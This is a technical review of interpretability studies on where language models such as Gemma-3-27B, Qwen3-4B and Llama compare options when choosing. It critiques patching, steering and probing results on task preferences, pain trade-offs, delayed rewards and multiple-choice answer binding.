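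Disruption could also contribute, in which case even the 31% overestimates the positional component. Sorting the unrelated recipients by their unpatched choice would separate these explanations. A slot code should reliably flip the choice in recipients that pick the other slot and have no effect in those that already pick the donor's slot, whereas disruption should sometimes change the choice even in the latter group. An identity code should have no effect in either group, because the donor's tasks are absent.

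The two conditions with one replaced task offer another test if one keeps the donor's preferred task and the other keeps its rejected task. On the identity account, keeping the preferred task should make flips more likely when the recipient would otherwise reject that task and less likely when the recipient would pick it anyway. With a slot code, flips should depend on the slot of the recipient's own choice, whichever task remains. The appendix reports only that both conditions fall between the baseline and the condition with two new tasks, so it doesn't show which pattern occurred.

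Renaming the labels gave a clearer result, lowering the flip rate only from about 84% to about 75%, so most of the effect does not depend on the letter. But "A" and "1" both come first in a familiar sequence, so a code for the first label might carry over from one to the other. A stricter test would list "Task B" above "Task A", so that the first label is no longer in the first slot.

### Why the follow-up flips more choices than the main experiment

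The follow-up baseline appears to use the same procedure as the main experiment, but its flip rate is about 84% rather than 56.9%. Each condition of the follow-up had at least 189 valid orderings. If the 200 orderings were a random sample, the difference would be more than seven standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Gilg and colleagues do not say how they chose the 200 orderings or explain the difference. The public code repository they list may contain the selection rule. The number of valid orderings also varies between conditions, from 189 to 395, so at least one condition must have used more than one recipient for some source orderings.

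If the researchers kept only pairs with a consistent preference, that would also raise the flip rate under a slot code, because pairs that follow the slot would no longer dilute it. For this to explain the whole difference, about 68% of the orderings in the main experiment would have to come from consistent pairs (0.569 / 0.84). The rough estimate above suggests the share is at least 74%, which would give a pooled rate of about 62%. Selecting consistent pairs could therefore explain most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

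Gilg and colleagues may instead have chosen orderings that had flipped in the main experiment. The 84% would then measure how often a flip repeats, and would be weak evidence of how common flips are. The comparison with unrelated tasks would also be unfair, because the selection would favour the original recipients but not the new ones. Some of the 53 points that they attribute to task identity would then result from the selection.

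The identity account would be strongest if the sample consisted mainly of pairs on which Gemma chooses by slot, because the donor and recipient would then prefer different tasks and an identity code would predict flips. The appendix's description of the main experiment reads as if this were the usual case. It calls the task that Gemma picks after a flip "the donor's preferred task", which is wrong for a pair with a consistent preference. Until the selection rule is known, the 84% could support either code. The main experiment is better evidence because it includes every pair of the 100 tasks.

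### A timeline by layer

Together with the steering and probing results, the patching results give an approximate order of events in Gemma.

| Layers | Steering the task tokens | Patching the end-of-turn token | Probes at the end-of-turn token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Weak | Near zero | Correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, then rising |
| 17 to 24 | Strong, with a peak at layer 23 | Near zero | Approaching the plateau |
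| 25 to 27 | Strong up to layer 26 | Rising | Plateau begins |
| 28 to 34 | Weaker | More than half of choices flip | Plateau, with a peak at layer 32 |
| 35 and above | Collapses above layer 35 | Near zero | Slow decline |

At layer 23, changing the vectors at the task tokens can redirect almost every choice, while transplanting the end-of-turn vector has almost no effect. By layer 28, transplanting the end-of-turn vector reverses most choices. The information that matters for the choice therefore seems to reach the end-of-turn token mainly between layers 24 and 28.

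Patches start to work at layer 25, where steering is still effective, so the two ranges overlap. Gilg and colleagues call them disjoint, which is true only of the steering range and the patching plateau. We would expect some overlap if several attention heads move the information over several layers. The ranges also come from different samples and interventions, so a difference of one or two layers means little.

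In the probe column, probes at the end-of-turn token remain accurate well beyond layer 35. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the late layers "still carry the answer", but these probes were trained on single tasks, so their late accuracy does not show that the token retains the choice between two tasks.

The choice may well remain there too. To check, researchers could train a probe at each layer on two-task prompts to predict which slot Gemma will pick, then test it on new tasks. If the layer 50 probe worked, the choice would still be readable from the token at that layer, even though later positions no longer use it. The probes could also show whether the choice is readable before layer 25, where patches have no lasting effect.

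### Comparison or storage

The transplant shows that the end-of-turn token holds enough information to reverse many choices. It does not show that Gemma compares the tasks there, because the token may have received a finished result from earlier tokens.

The steering results limit how early the comparison can finish. Lowering only the first task's value at layer 23 still seems to affect the model's choice, so some later token position must read that task above this layer, at least when steering has changed its value.

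This leaves three possible places for the comparison. The first is the second task's tokens, around layers 24 to 27. The model would have to move the first task's value to those tokens, compare it with the second task's value there, and pass the result to the end-of-turn token, all within a few layers. This is possible, but it leaves little room for the early comparison described at the start.

The comparison could instead happen at the end-of-turn token, which would collect both values in about the same layers and store the outcome. This is the simplest explanation that fits the timeline, because a single position would collect both values just before transplants start to work. But the transplant results would look the same if the end-of-turn token had received the outcome from the last word of the second task.

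The third possibility is that the end-of-turn token holds a separate value for each slot, and a later position reads both values at layer 35 and favours the slot with the larger one. Swapping the order of the options can't distinguish this from a finished choice. The condition with two unrelated tasks can't either, because values tied to slots could also be applied to tasks that weren't in the donor prompt.

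Varying only the losing task could help show whether the end-of-turn token stores a finished choice or a value for each slot. The comedy could stay first while the second task changes from the organising tips to the bribery request, and Gemma would pick the first slot both times. If the token stores only which slot won, the relevant part of its state should stay the same, but if it stores a value for each slot, the second value should fall from 1.28 to 0. The state would also change if the token stored only the difference between the two values, so the test would need to vary both values and check whether they can be read separately.

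The patching test for early comparison copies the second task's tokens between prompts that differ only in the first task. It would be most informative at layers 24 to 27. If it had no effect there, the comparison would more likely happen at the end-of-turn token or later.

The transplant also doesn't show that Gemma needs the end-of-turn token to choose. Blocking later positions from attending to that token, while still letting them attend to both tasks, would test this. If Gemma then kept its usual preferences, it could choose without the token, even though the choice is available there.

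### Evidence from other models

Gilg and colleagues report this transplant only for Gemma-3-27B, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the order swap on another model. Trying it on Qwen-3.5-122B, which they also studied, would be informative because steering had little effect there, and a transplant doesn't require finding the right steering direction or strength. If the transplant flipped Qwen's choices, steering probably had little effect because of the direction or layers tested. If it failed at every token after the options, Qwen might spread its choice over several positions.

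The most comparable result comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). It patched the residual stream at each of the 34 token positions of a prompt, moving the answer towards "short" in one set of runs and "long" in the other, and averaged the effects over 160 classification pairs. In both directions, the largest effects were at the last token, from about layer 20 to layer 35. The paper describes the model as reading the goal, then the question, and deciding at the end.

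The effect of patching at the last token builds up over several layers. By layer 27, the end of a seven-layer window, patching had recovered 84% of the difference between the runs in one direction and 80% in the other. Five of those layers contributed 68% and 62% of the full recovery. As in Gemma, information that controls the answer gathers late in the prompt over a short run of layers.

The two late patterns mean different things, however. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, as in Variengien and Winsor's experiments, the last token directly produces the output, so a patch in the highest layers must change the answer. The drop at layer 35 therefore has no counterpart in those experiments. To find one in another model, researchers would have to patch a token that comes after the options but before the answer.

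## Changing what an option offers: pain, delay and arbitrary numbers

Swapping the order of two options doesn't change their values. To trace value through the network, researchers have to make one option better or worse, for example by attaching pain to it, or change the prompt in another way that favours one option, such as adding a deadline that only that option can meet. The donor and recipient prompts then differ in what an option is worth, and patching can show which positions carry that difference.

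### Choices with adjustable terms

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* tests Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller Google model, with a simple game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, with the goal of maximising points. Some versions add that choosing 3 will bring a momentary feeling of pain, or that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. The prompt gives the intensity either as a rating from 1 to 10 or in words such as "very mild".

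| Terms | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Pain on 3, as a rating | 494 of 498 | 0 of 498 |
| Pain on 3, in words | 393 of 399 | 2 of 399 |
| Pleasure on 2, as a rating | 486 of 497 | 4 of 497 |
| Pleasure on 2, in words | 1 of 400 | 397 of 400 |

The model never accepted pain that came with a rating, even a rating of 1. The terms affect the choice, but the results don't show that the model weighs pain against points, because a rule of avoiding pain would produce the same choices. Testing for a trade-off would require putting more than one point at stake.

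*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* studies Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 36-layer model from Alibaba. A typical prompt asks the head of a household to choose between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. A later line gives the time horizon that counts, such as 8 months. Changing this line changes which option is better, while the wording of both options stays the same.

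The horizon comes after the options in the prompt, which limits what the experiment can show. Under causal attention, the vectors at the options' tokens can't depend on it. They can hold the amounts, the delays and perhaps some general appeal, but the network has to combine these with the horizon at a later position. The design therefore guarantees that some valuation happens after the options, regardless of what the model does when all the relevant terms come first.

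The model also handles these horizons badly. The researchers tested horizons of one to five years, when only the 6-month option could pay out in time. The model still picked the 10-year option in 47% to 53% of prompts, which the researchers traced to the order of the options. Without a horizon, its preference was stable when the order changed. In prompts with a horizon, a patch that changes the answer may therefore be changing which position the model picks rather than which option it prefers.

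### Transplants near the end of the prompt

In the pain game, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 15, separately over the pleasure prompts and the pain prompts. They then replaced that vector in individual prompts with one of the two averages. The logit for "2" was 1.25 above the logit for "3" both before and after the replacement.

This null result is weak evidence about whether the last token carries the choice, partly because the donors were poorly suited to testing it. In three of the four conditions with pain or pleasure, the model almost always chose 2. Both averages therefore come largely from prompts with the same answer, so even a perfect transplant of the choice would often have left the answer unchanged. The version with points only, in which the model always chose 3, would have made a better donor. The researchers suggest matching donors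 on intensity and wording.

The patch may also have come too early, since the study covers only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. In Gemma-3-27B, end-of-turn transplants flip more than half of the choices from layer 28 of 62, which is about the same relative depth as layer 19 in the smaller model. If the choice reaches the last token at a similar depth there, the layers above 15 would have copied it again from the unpatched part of the prompt.

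The study of delayed rewards patched 71 pairs of prompts. The researchers first had to match token positions between prompts of different lengths. They used the section headings that all prompts share, such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT", as anchors and interpolated between them. For example, if a section has 12 tokens in one prompt and 16 in the other, the ninth token of the first corresponds to the twelfth of the second. This keeps the sections aligned, but it matches tokens within a section by position, so it can pair a number with a unit.

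They then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time, in both directions. The attention block of layer 24 had the largest effect, with a noising score of about 0.56. The attention block of layer 21 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 35 and 31 came next, at about 0.24 to 0.31. When they patched the whole residual stream, the denoising score rose steeply between layers 19 and 24 and then stayed close to 1.

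The paper describes these patches as covering all positions at once, which is hard to reconcile with the low scores in early layers. If a patch replaced the state at every position in layer 5, the remaining layers would receive only the donor's information and would give the donor's answer. Either the patches left out some of the tokens that differ between the prompts, or the interpolation scrambled them. The curve resembles the one for patches at the last token alone, so it probably shows the layer at which the answer reaches that token.

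Noising had larger effects than denoising in the most important attention blocks. The researchers conclude that these blocks are necessary but not sufficient, because other parts of the network hold the same information. In 57 of the 71 pairs, however, both prompts state a time horizon, so both runs contain a normal choice, as in an order swap. The gap could instead arise because the model is easier to move towards one answer than the other. The same model shows such an asymmetry when it classifies goals as short-term or long-term, taking two to four more layers to suppress "short" when the answer is "long" than to suppress "long" when the answer is "short".

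Ten of the pairs have no time horizon in either prompt. The model still answers the two prompts in each pair differently, so they must differ in something else, presumably the rewards, the delays or the layout of the options. These pairs come closest to changing an option's own terms. In them, the effect of noising attention was concentrated in layers 21 and 22, and noising the feed-forward blocks had little effect. The researchers infer that the late feed-forward blocks process the stated horizon rather than the preference. This is plausible, but it rests on only ten pairs.

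### When the choice becomes visible

The same study used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At the end-of-turn token, the vectors were ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, but prompts that led to the sooner reward overlapped with those that led to the later one. Three tokens later, at the role marker, the two groups were clearly separate. The researchers conclude that, across these few tokens, attention turns the horizon into a choice.

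This would put the choice slightly later than in Gemma-3-27B, where the end-of-turn token already holds enough information to flip many choices. But the overlap is weak evidence that the choice is absent, because a choice can be present without being among the largest sources of variation. In another of the study's datasets, the first two principal components showed no difference between prompts completed with short-term and long-term options, but a probe told them apart with 99.2% accuracy.

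The separation at the later tokens also needs another explanation, because it appears before layers 18 to 24, where the researchers place the transformation. At the role marker, the groups are already apart in early layers, and at the newline after it they are apart at layer 0. This early separation must come from some feature of the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the horizon or the order of the options, so it doesn't show when the network makes the choice. Patching each of these tokens would be a better test.

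### Steering at the last token

For the pain game, the researchers also steered along the difference between the average pleasure and pain vectors. At the last token, the largest effect came from adding this direction to the attention output of layer 14. At the strongest doses, the lead of "2" over "3" rose by 2.00 or fell by 2.19. Counting only these two answers, the probability of choosing 2 rose from 78% to 96% or fell to 28%. Steering the residual stream after layer 15 had a weaker effect, changing the lead by between +0.94 and −1.56.

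The researchers take this as evidence that late attention brings the pain and pleasure information to the last token. However, a layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output is the same as adding it to the residual stream halfway through the layer. The stronger effect must come from the direction, which the researchers calculated separately at each site, or from the layer where they added it, so it doesn't show that the attention block normally carries the choice.

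Small doses had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the effect reversed, with the pleasure direction favouring 3. The expected sign is also unclear, because a pleasure vector at the last token isn't tied to either option. In a prompt that attaches pain to 3, it could make 3 seem less unpleasant, which should favour 3, or it could activate a general association between pleasure and 2. Steering the clause about one option, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks, would avoid this ambiguity.

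To see whether particular attention heads were responsible, the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads in layer 14 with average outputs. They measured how much further the lead of "2" moved with pleasure averages than with pain averages.

| Heads swapped | Difference in the lead of "2" |
|---|---|
| Head 0 or head 1 alone | 0 |
| Head 2 or head 3 alone | 0.063 |
| Heads 1 to 3 together | 0 |
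| All 16 heads | 0.188 |
| The whole attention output as one vector | 0.063 |

They conclude that the effect is spread over many heads, but the numbers are too small and inconsistent to establish this. They tested only four heads individually. The interventions in the last two rows should be nearly the same, yet their effects differ by a factor of three. All the values are multiples of 1/16, up to rounding, which suggests the model ran at low numerical precision. In that case, the effect of a single head is one rounding step.

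Probes at the last token perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the earliest layers. Much of this separation could come from the words alone. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score probably understates how well word counts can separate the prompts. Since "pain" occurs in only one group and "pleasure" only in the other, a well-fitted word counter should make no errors.

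In the study of delayed rewards, steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, while the most accurate probe was at layer 26. Strong steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. In Gemma-3-27B, the best steering layers also come before the best probe layers.

### Preference or any two-way answer

The layers that matter for choosing between rewards might matter for any question with two possible answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes a useful comparison, because the same model also had to classify goals as short-term or long-term, which doesn't require it to prefer anything. For example, the donor prompt might be about cooking a warm dinner for the family, and the recipient prompt about becoming a top chef in the city.

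| | Choosing between rewards | Classifying a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Main window in the residual stream | Layers 20 to 24 | Layers 20 to 27 |
| Most important attention blocks | 24, 21 | 24, 26, 30 |
| Most important feed-forward blocks | 35, 31 | 18, 8 to 11, 27 |

The two tasks share their most important attention block and much of the same window, but they depend on different feed-forward blocks. The researchers leave open whether the overlap reflects a shared representation of time or just a shared way of producing an answer. The second explanation seems sufficient, because both prompts end with a choice between two answers, and the network has to bring the relevant information to the last token before it can write one. If that explanation is right, layer 24's attention block may have no special connection with preference.

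A control question with two arbitrary answers, such as whether a word in the prompt begins with a vowel, would help settle this. If layer 24 were just as important there, researchers would have to look elsewhere for the part of the computation that depends on value.

### Comparing two models instead of two prompts

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations between the original Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each of 80 prompts, Chaudhury measured the log probability of a reply that people had preferred minus that of one they had rejected. Copying a single layer's activations from the tuned model into the original raised this difference, mainly for layers in the middle of the network, and Chaudhury identifies layer 8 of 16 as the main site.

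An effect at layer 8 would show where tuning changed the network's processing, but not where the network compares options. A layer that works the same way in both models has no effect in this test, even if it does all the comparing. The network also scores each reply in a separate run, as in Kirin's study, so it has nothing to compare.

Chaudhury reports a large effect from patching the middle layers and little from patching the late ones, but this localisation is doubtful. If a patch replaces the entire output of the last layer, the original model should behave almost exactly like the tuned one, so the effect there should equal the full difference between the two models. A small effect in the late layers would then mean that the models differ little, and that the mid-layer patches pushed the original model well past the tuned one. That looks more like a mismatch between one model's activations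 and the other's layers than a transfer of learned preferences.

Chaudhury also fitted a regression that predicts the gain from how far apart the two models' activations are at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that layer 8 carries the improvement.

### Arbitrary numbers

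Prompts about pain or delay also draw on a lot of other knowledge. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) avoided both by asking models for a number between 1 and 30. Every number in that range is an equally good answer, but Qwen3-4B assigned about 79% of the probability to 17 in one set of prompts.

The researchers looked for a single neuron, meaning one of the intermediate numbers inside a feed-forward block, that could shift this preference, and selected one in layer 29. When the request gave a range of 1 to 40, setting this neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77% across 16 new wordings. None of 100 random neurons raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. One neuron just before the answer can redirect a choice among valid options, although the researchers selected this one because it had a large effect of this kind.

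With the range back at 1 to 30, adding a fixed amount to the same neuron changed the probabilities in a similar way in all 18 prompts. For each prompt, the typical change in the other 17 predicted the new distribution with 89% less error than assuming no change. The edit affected more than whether the number began with 1 or 2. A prediction that got the first digit exactly right but left the relative odds within each group of numbers unchanged could remove at most 41% of the error.

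In one prompt, the edit changed the answer from 17 to 15. The model writes each digit as a separate token, so both runs began with "1". Huang and Liu made the edit only at the position before that digit. The text through the "1" was identical in both runs, but the next digit still differed, so the position of the "1" must have got the difference by attending to the edited position.

Attention reads a position through its key vectors, which affect how much weight the position gets, and its value vectors, which determine what information it passes on. ("Value" here does not refer to how good an option is.) Huang and Liu swapped these vectors at the edited position between the two runs. Swapping them in layers 32 and 33 alone moved the logit difference between "7" and "5" by about 68% of the edit's total effect, and most of this came from the value vectors.

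| Recipient | Logit difference ("7" minus "5") before | After swapping layers 32 and 33 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited run | +0.390 | +0.104 | Stays 17 |
| Edited run | −0.030 | +0.257 | Changes from 15 to 17 |

The two swaps had almost the same effect on the logits, but only one changed the answer, because the run it edited was much closer to a tie. Flip rates for preferences between tasks can mislead in the same way when one side of a pair is closer to a tie than the other.

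### How later layers reshape an effect

Huang and Liu then looked for the attention heads that read the edited position. In layer 33, they compared the effect of replacing head 26's output to the effect of replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads. Most of the layer's effect came from head 26.

| Effect on the lead of "7" over "5" | Head 26 | Other 31 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Directly through the output of layer 33 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
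| After all later layers | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| After later layers, with the feed-forward outputs of layers 34 and 35 held fixed | 0.033 | 0.031 |

The two replacements had direct effects of equal size on the logits for "7" and "5", but the final effect of the one at head 26 was about 4.5 times as large. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when the researchers stopped the last two feed-forward blocks from responding to the replacement. Those blocks must have responded to something in head 26's output that the direct effect didn't capture.

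The pattern was less clear in a second prompt, where holding the same blocks fixed reversed which replacement had the slightly larger effect. The model answered 17 throughout. Huang and Liu also screened 12 new wordings, but only one met their conditions for the test. With that wording, the feed-forward blocks again accounted for much of the gap, and the answer again stayed 17.

The change from 17 to 15 was the only change in the most probable number across 199 conditions. Before the edit, the log-odds of 17 over 15 in this prompt were 0.39, compared with a median of about 19.8 across all 18 prompts. A shift of a few tenths can decide a near tie, but it would not change the most probable number in most of the other prompts.

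These experiments can't test whether option tokens store values, because the prompt names only the ends of the range and never lists 15 or 17. They are more relevant to the late part of the process. A state transplanted into Gemma's end-of-turn token also passes through many layers before it changes the letter, and those layers can enlarge or shrink its effect, so the size of the final effect is a poor measure of how much of the choice the token held.

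### Patching the words of an option

None of these studies changes what one option offers and then patches the tokens that describe it, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a model's preferences. This is the main gap in the evidence, because that experiment would be the most direct way to find out whether the value at those tokens affects the choice in ordinary runs. Steering Gemma's task tokens comes close, but it adds a vector instead of patching in a state that the network produced itself.

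The classification prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* offer a partial substitute. Patches at the words describing the goal affected the answer when applied in layers 0 to 19. Patches at the words "short-term or long-term", which come after the goal, affected it when applied in layers 12 to 26.

The patch at "short-term or long-term" has the same form as the test for early comparison. Those words are identical in the donor and the recipient, so the patch can only carry information that their tokens hold from the goal before them. In this model, then, the tokens that name the possible answers can hold information from earlier in the prompt, and later positions use it. But that information may just be a copy of the goal's content. Because the model isn't comparing the worth of two options here, the result shows that information can pass through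 these tokens, but not that preferences depend on it.

The pain game would be easy to adapt for a real test. Option A could offer 5 points with pain rated 2, and option B 7 points with pain rated 6. If the model chooses A, raising A's pain from 2 to 9 should make it switch to B. Only one digit changes, so every token has an exact counterpart in the other prompt and no interpolation is necessary. The topic and wording also stay the same, which removes most of the content differences that usually come with a difference in value.

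Copying the activations at A's tokens from the mild-pain run into the severe-pain run, one layer at a time, would show up to which layer later positions still use them. Copying only those at B's tokens would test for early comparison. Researchers could then vary A's pain from 1 to 9. If the tokens hold a value, the logits should shift gradually with the rating, whereas a label such as "painful" would have about the same effect at every level. Researchers would first have to confirm that the model trades pain against points, which Gemma-2-9B did not do when only one point was at stake.

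## Multiple-choice questions with a correct answer

Researchers have copied activations at the end of each option in exam-style questions and measured how the answer changes. This comes closer to the experiment that is missing for preferences. Exam-style questions suit this kind of experiment because the experimenter knows which option is better without inferring it from the model's choices, and can change an option's content, slot and label separately.

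*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), tests two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), on multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt states that an object is white and asks for its colour. It lists "(A) white", "(B) grey", "(C) black" and "(D) brown" on separate lines and ends with "Answer: (". The next token is the letter, so the answer position is the opening bracket.

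The study uses 100 colour questions and 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy test set. The colour questions come from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), an earlier study of the stages in which models select and promote an answer letter. Wong and colleagues replaced named objects, such as a banana, with "this object", so the model has to use the prompt rather than its memory.

### Moving slots and labels separately

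When options are labelled in the usual order, each letter always has the same position. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about scientific literature, chose "D" for 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so the system might have favoured either the letter or the last position. The researchers reduced the bias by moving the answer texts between fixed labels and taking a majority vote, but this cannot show which explanation is right, because D stays last.

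In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, the order of the options still affected the answers after the labels were removed, according to *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). At least part of the order effect therefore comes from an option's position rather than its label.

Wong and colleagues altered their prompts in two ways. The table shows the first two lines of each version.

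| Prompt | First line | Second line | Slot of the correct answer | Letter of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white | (B) grey | First | A |
| Labels swapped | (B) white | (A) grey | First | B |
| Contents swapped | (A) grey | (B) white | Second | B |

Both changes turn the correct letter from A to B, but only swapping the contents changes the slot of the correct answer.

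### Reading correctness at the end of each option

Wong and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at the line break after each option to distinguish the option the model would select from the other three. They trained it on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and tested it on the rest. The probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end of the network. Without retraining, the probe also identified the right option on every colour question from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen.

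A probe trained on the colour questions might have learned only to detect a word that already appeared in the question. Training on science questions makes this less likely, but repetition could still be the cue on the colour questions.

At the first option's line break, the network has not yet processed the other options, so the probe can only read a judgment of that option. The network can already judge it because the question comes before the options. At the last line break, the network could also judge the option by eliminating the others. Wong and colleagues report one accuracy for all four positions, so it is unclear how much elimination contributes. Their labels also don't distinguish the correct option from the one the model selects, which is reasonable on easy questions. Separating the two would require questions that the model gets wrong.

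The study also found that the vectors at an option's label depend on whether the previous option was correct. At the letter "C", for example, they fall into different groups depending on whether B was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. The network could be recording whether a correct option has already appeared, which would be a simple form of early comparison. It is also possible that attention just copies this information from the previous line and the network doesn't use it later.

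### The winner's slot before its letter

To find out when the model chooses among the four options, Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to predict its choice. They applied it at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probe could predict the choice from the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the later tokens, the probe performed poorly until the late layers, where it improved sharply.

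The researchers trained these probes on prompts with the usual labels, where the first slot is always A, the second B, and so on. They then assigned the letters at random, kept the texts in the same order, and tested the same probes again. A probe that reads the slot should still find the winner's slot, but its prediction should match the winner's letter only about a quarter of the time.

| Probed position | Predicting the winner's slot | Predicting the winner's letter |
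|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| End of "Answer: (" | Fails near the answer | Nearly perfect in late layers |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option by its place in the list (its slot) and then finds the matching letter, a step they call binding. The probe results are convincing evidence for this order, but the probe's failure on reassigned labels at the opening bracket doesn't rule out that the slot is also present there. If the letter is easier to read at that position, a probe trained on ordinary labels would learn to use the letter and fail when the labels are reassigned. Training separate slot and letter probes on prompts with random labels would show whether each position holds the slot, the letter or both.

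### Patching along a probe's direction

To test whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues used the single-direction patch introduced earlier, with the probe's direction w as the direction to copy:

r_patched = r_corrupt + (s_clean − s_corrupt) · w

Here s_clean = w · r_clean is the donor's score on the probe, and s_corrupt = w · r_corrupt is the recipient's.

Here is an example with three numbers per vector instead of thousands. Let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the donor, the vector after "(A) white" is (0, 5, 2), so its score is 4. In the recipient, the vector after "(A) grey" is (1, −2, 5), so its score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The difference is 5, so the patch adds 5w = (3, 4, 0) to the recipient's vector. The result is (4, 2, 5), and its score is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, as in the donor. The third number is still 5 because its weight in w is 0, and the first two changed only as much as needed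 to reach the donor's score.

The study measures the effect with the normalised score described earlier, but uses the raw logit of the donor's answer instead of a logit difference. A patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also score well, so these scores do not measure how many answers changed.

With two altered options, the researchers can match the line breaks by content, copying from the one after "white" to the one after "white", or by label, copying from option A to option A. They patched both the winner and the option that had changed places with it.

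| Patch at the options' line breaks | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Probe direction, matched by label | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Whole vector, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Whole vector, matched by label | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

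### A correctness score that affects the answer

The single direction works only when the patch matches options by label, so Wong and colleagues infer that it is tied to the label. They suggest that it may help later layers connect the winning option to its letter.

A simpler explanation is that the direction holds only how correct an option is, not its label. "White" is correct in both the donor and the recipient, so matching by content replaces its high score with another high score, and the low score of "grey" with another low score. The answer shouldn't change, and the scores near zero fit this. Matching by label gives "grey" the high score and "white" the low one, so the model should choose "grey". Because "grey" has label A in both altered prompts, the logit for "A" should rise. The first two rows of the table have this pattern in both models.

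On this reading, the result is good evidence that later positions use an evaluation stored at the end of each option. The patch also avoids a problem with steering, because it transfers a difference that occurs in the model's own runs. But in Qwen, the direction accounts for less than half of the effect. The study does not report the layer or dataset behind these scores, or a comparison with a random direction. The negative score for Llama also suggests that the direction measures more than correctness, perhaps because its scale depends somewhat on the slot.

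When the labels swap and the whole-vector patch matches options by content, the donor and recipient vectors represent the same word in the same slot, and the word is equally correct in both. The main difference is the letter. In Llama, the patch restores the donor's answer completely (1.02), although the recipient's text still reads "(B) white". The vector at the line break must therefore also carry the option's letter, and later positions must take the letter from there. The model can associate an option with its letter before writing the answer, even if the winning option's letter becomes readable only near the answer.

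The 0.178 for Llama is harder to explain. Wong and colleagues suggest that pasting the vector for "white" after the word "grey" creates a mismatch, but that alone doesn't explain why the same patch scores 0.937 with swapped labels. That patch also pastes "white" after "grey", and into a different slot as well. If both kinds of patch used the same layers, the rest of the vector must have counteracted most of the probe direction's own effect in the contents-swapped prompts.

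### A winner that probes can read but patches cannot change

The researchers also patched the signal that names the winner, using the formula

r_patched = r_corrupt + P(r_clean − r_corrupt)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that affects the four-way probe's output, which lies in a subspace of at most four dimensions. The patch had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at "Answer". The score began to rise at the colon and rose sharply to above 1 at the opening bracket.

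A probe can read the winning option at the tokens just after the options, but changing what the probe reads there barely affects the model's answer.

At the line break, the probe detects which slot holds the winner. Swapping the labels leaves the winner in the first slot, so the patch replaces "first" with "first" and the null result is expected. Only the contents-swapped prompts test whether the model relies on this signal, because there the patch changes "second" to "first". A model that relied on it should then choose the first line, "(A) grey", but the logit for "A" hardly rose.

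The success at the opening bracket is also less informative than it looks. The model's output comes from that position, so the directions that distinguish the letters in the last layers there must affect the answer. It is unclear why the slot signal at the earlier line break has so little effect.

### The two-stage account

Wong and colleagues describe their two stages in slightly different ways. In their discussion, they write that the model selects a winner just after the last option and later routes that winner to its letter. If so, replacing the stored winner should change the answer. The null result therefore counts against this version, unless the patch failed to replace the stored winner.

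The paper's discussion of the patching describes the first stage differently, saying that the options' line breaks hold separate evaluations and that the words "Answer: (" prompt the model to turn these into a single choice. This description fits the experiments better, because patching the evaluations changes the answer while patching the early winner signal does not. It also resembles the stored-values account of preferences, in which each option has a separate evaluation and a later step combines them.

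In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option questions, sometimes preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They found that attention heads at the final position read directly from the options' ending tokens and copy whichever option they attend to. A single number at each ending token largely determines how much attention that option gets.

When Sun and colleagues raised this number for one option, only in the attention of those heads, the models chose that option more often. The effect appeared in four model families, including Gemma 3. In Llama-3, restoring only the original attention pattern of one such head raised the probability of the correct answer by about 42 percentage points, compared with 47 points for restoring the head's whole output. Attention weights sum to one, so an option with a higher number gains weight at the expense of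 the others. The comparison can therefore happen as the heads attend to the options, without a winner already being represented at the last option's line break.

### Other explanations for the failed patch

Patching the winner subspace may have had almost no effect because the subspace was too small. Wong and colleagues raise a similar concern about their single correctness direction. But that direction had a large effect despite having fewer dimensions than the winner subspace, so size can't be the whole explanation. The effect depends on whether the subspace contains the directions that later layers use, and training a probe doesn't select for those directions.

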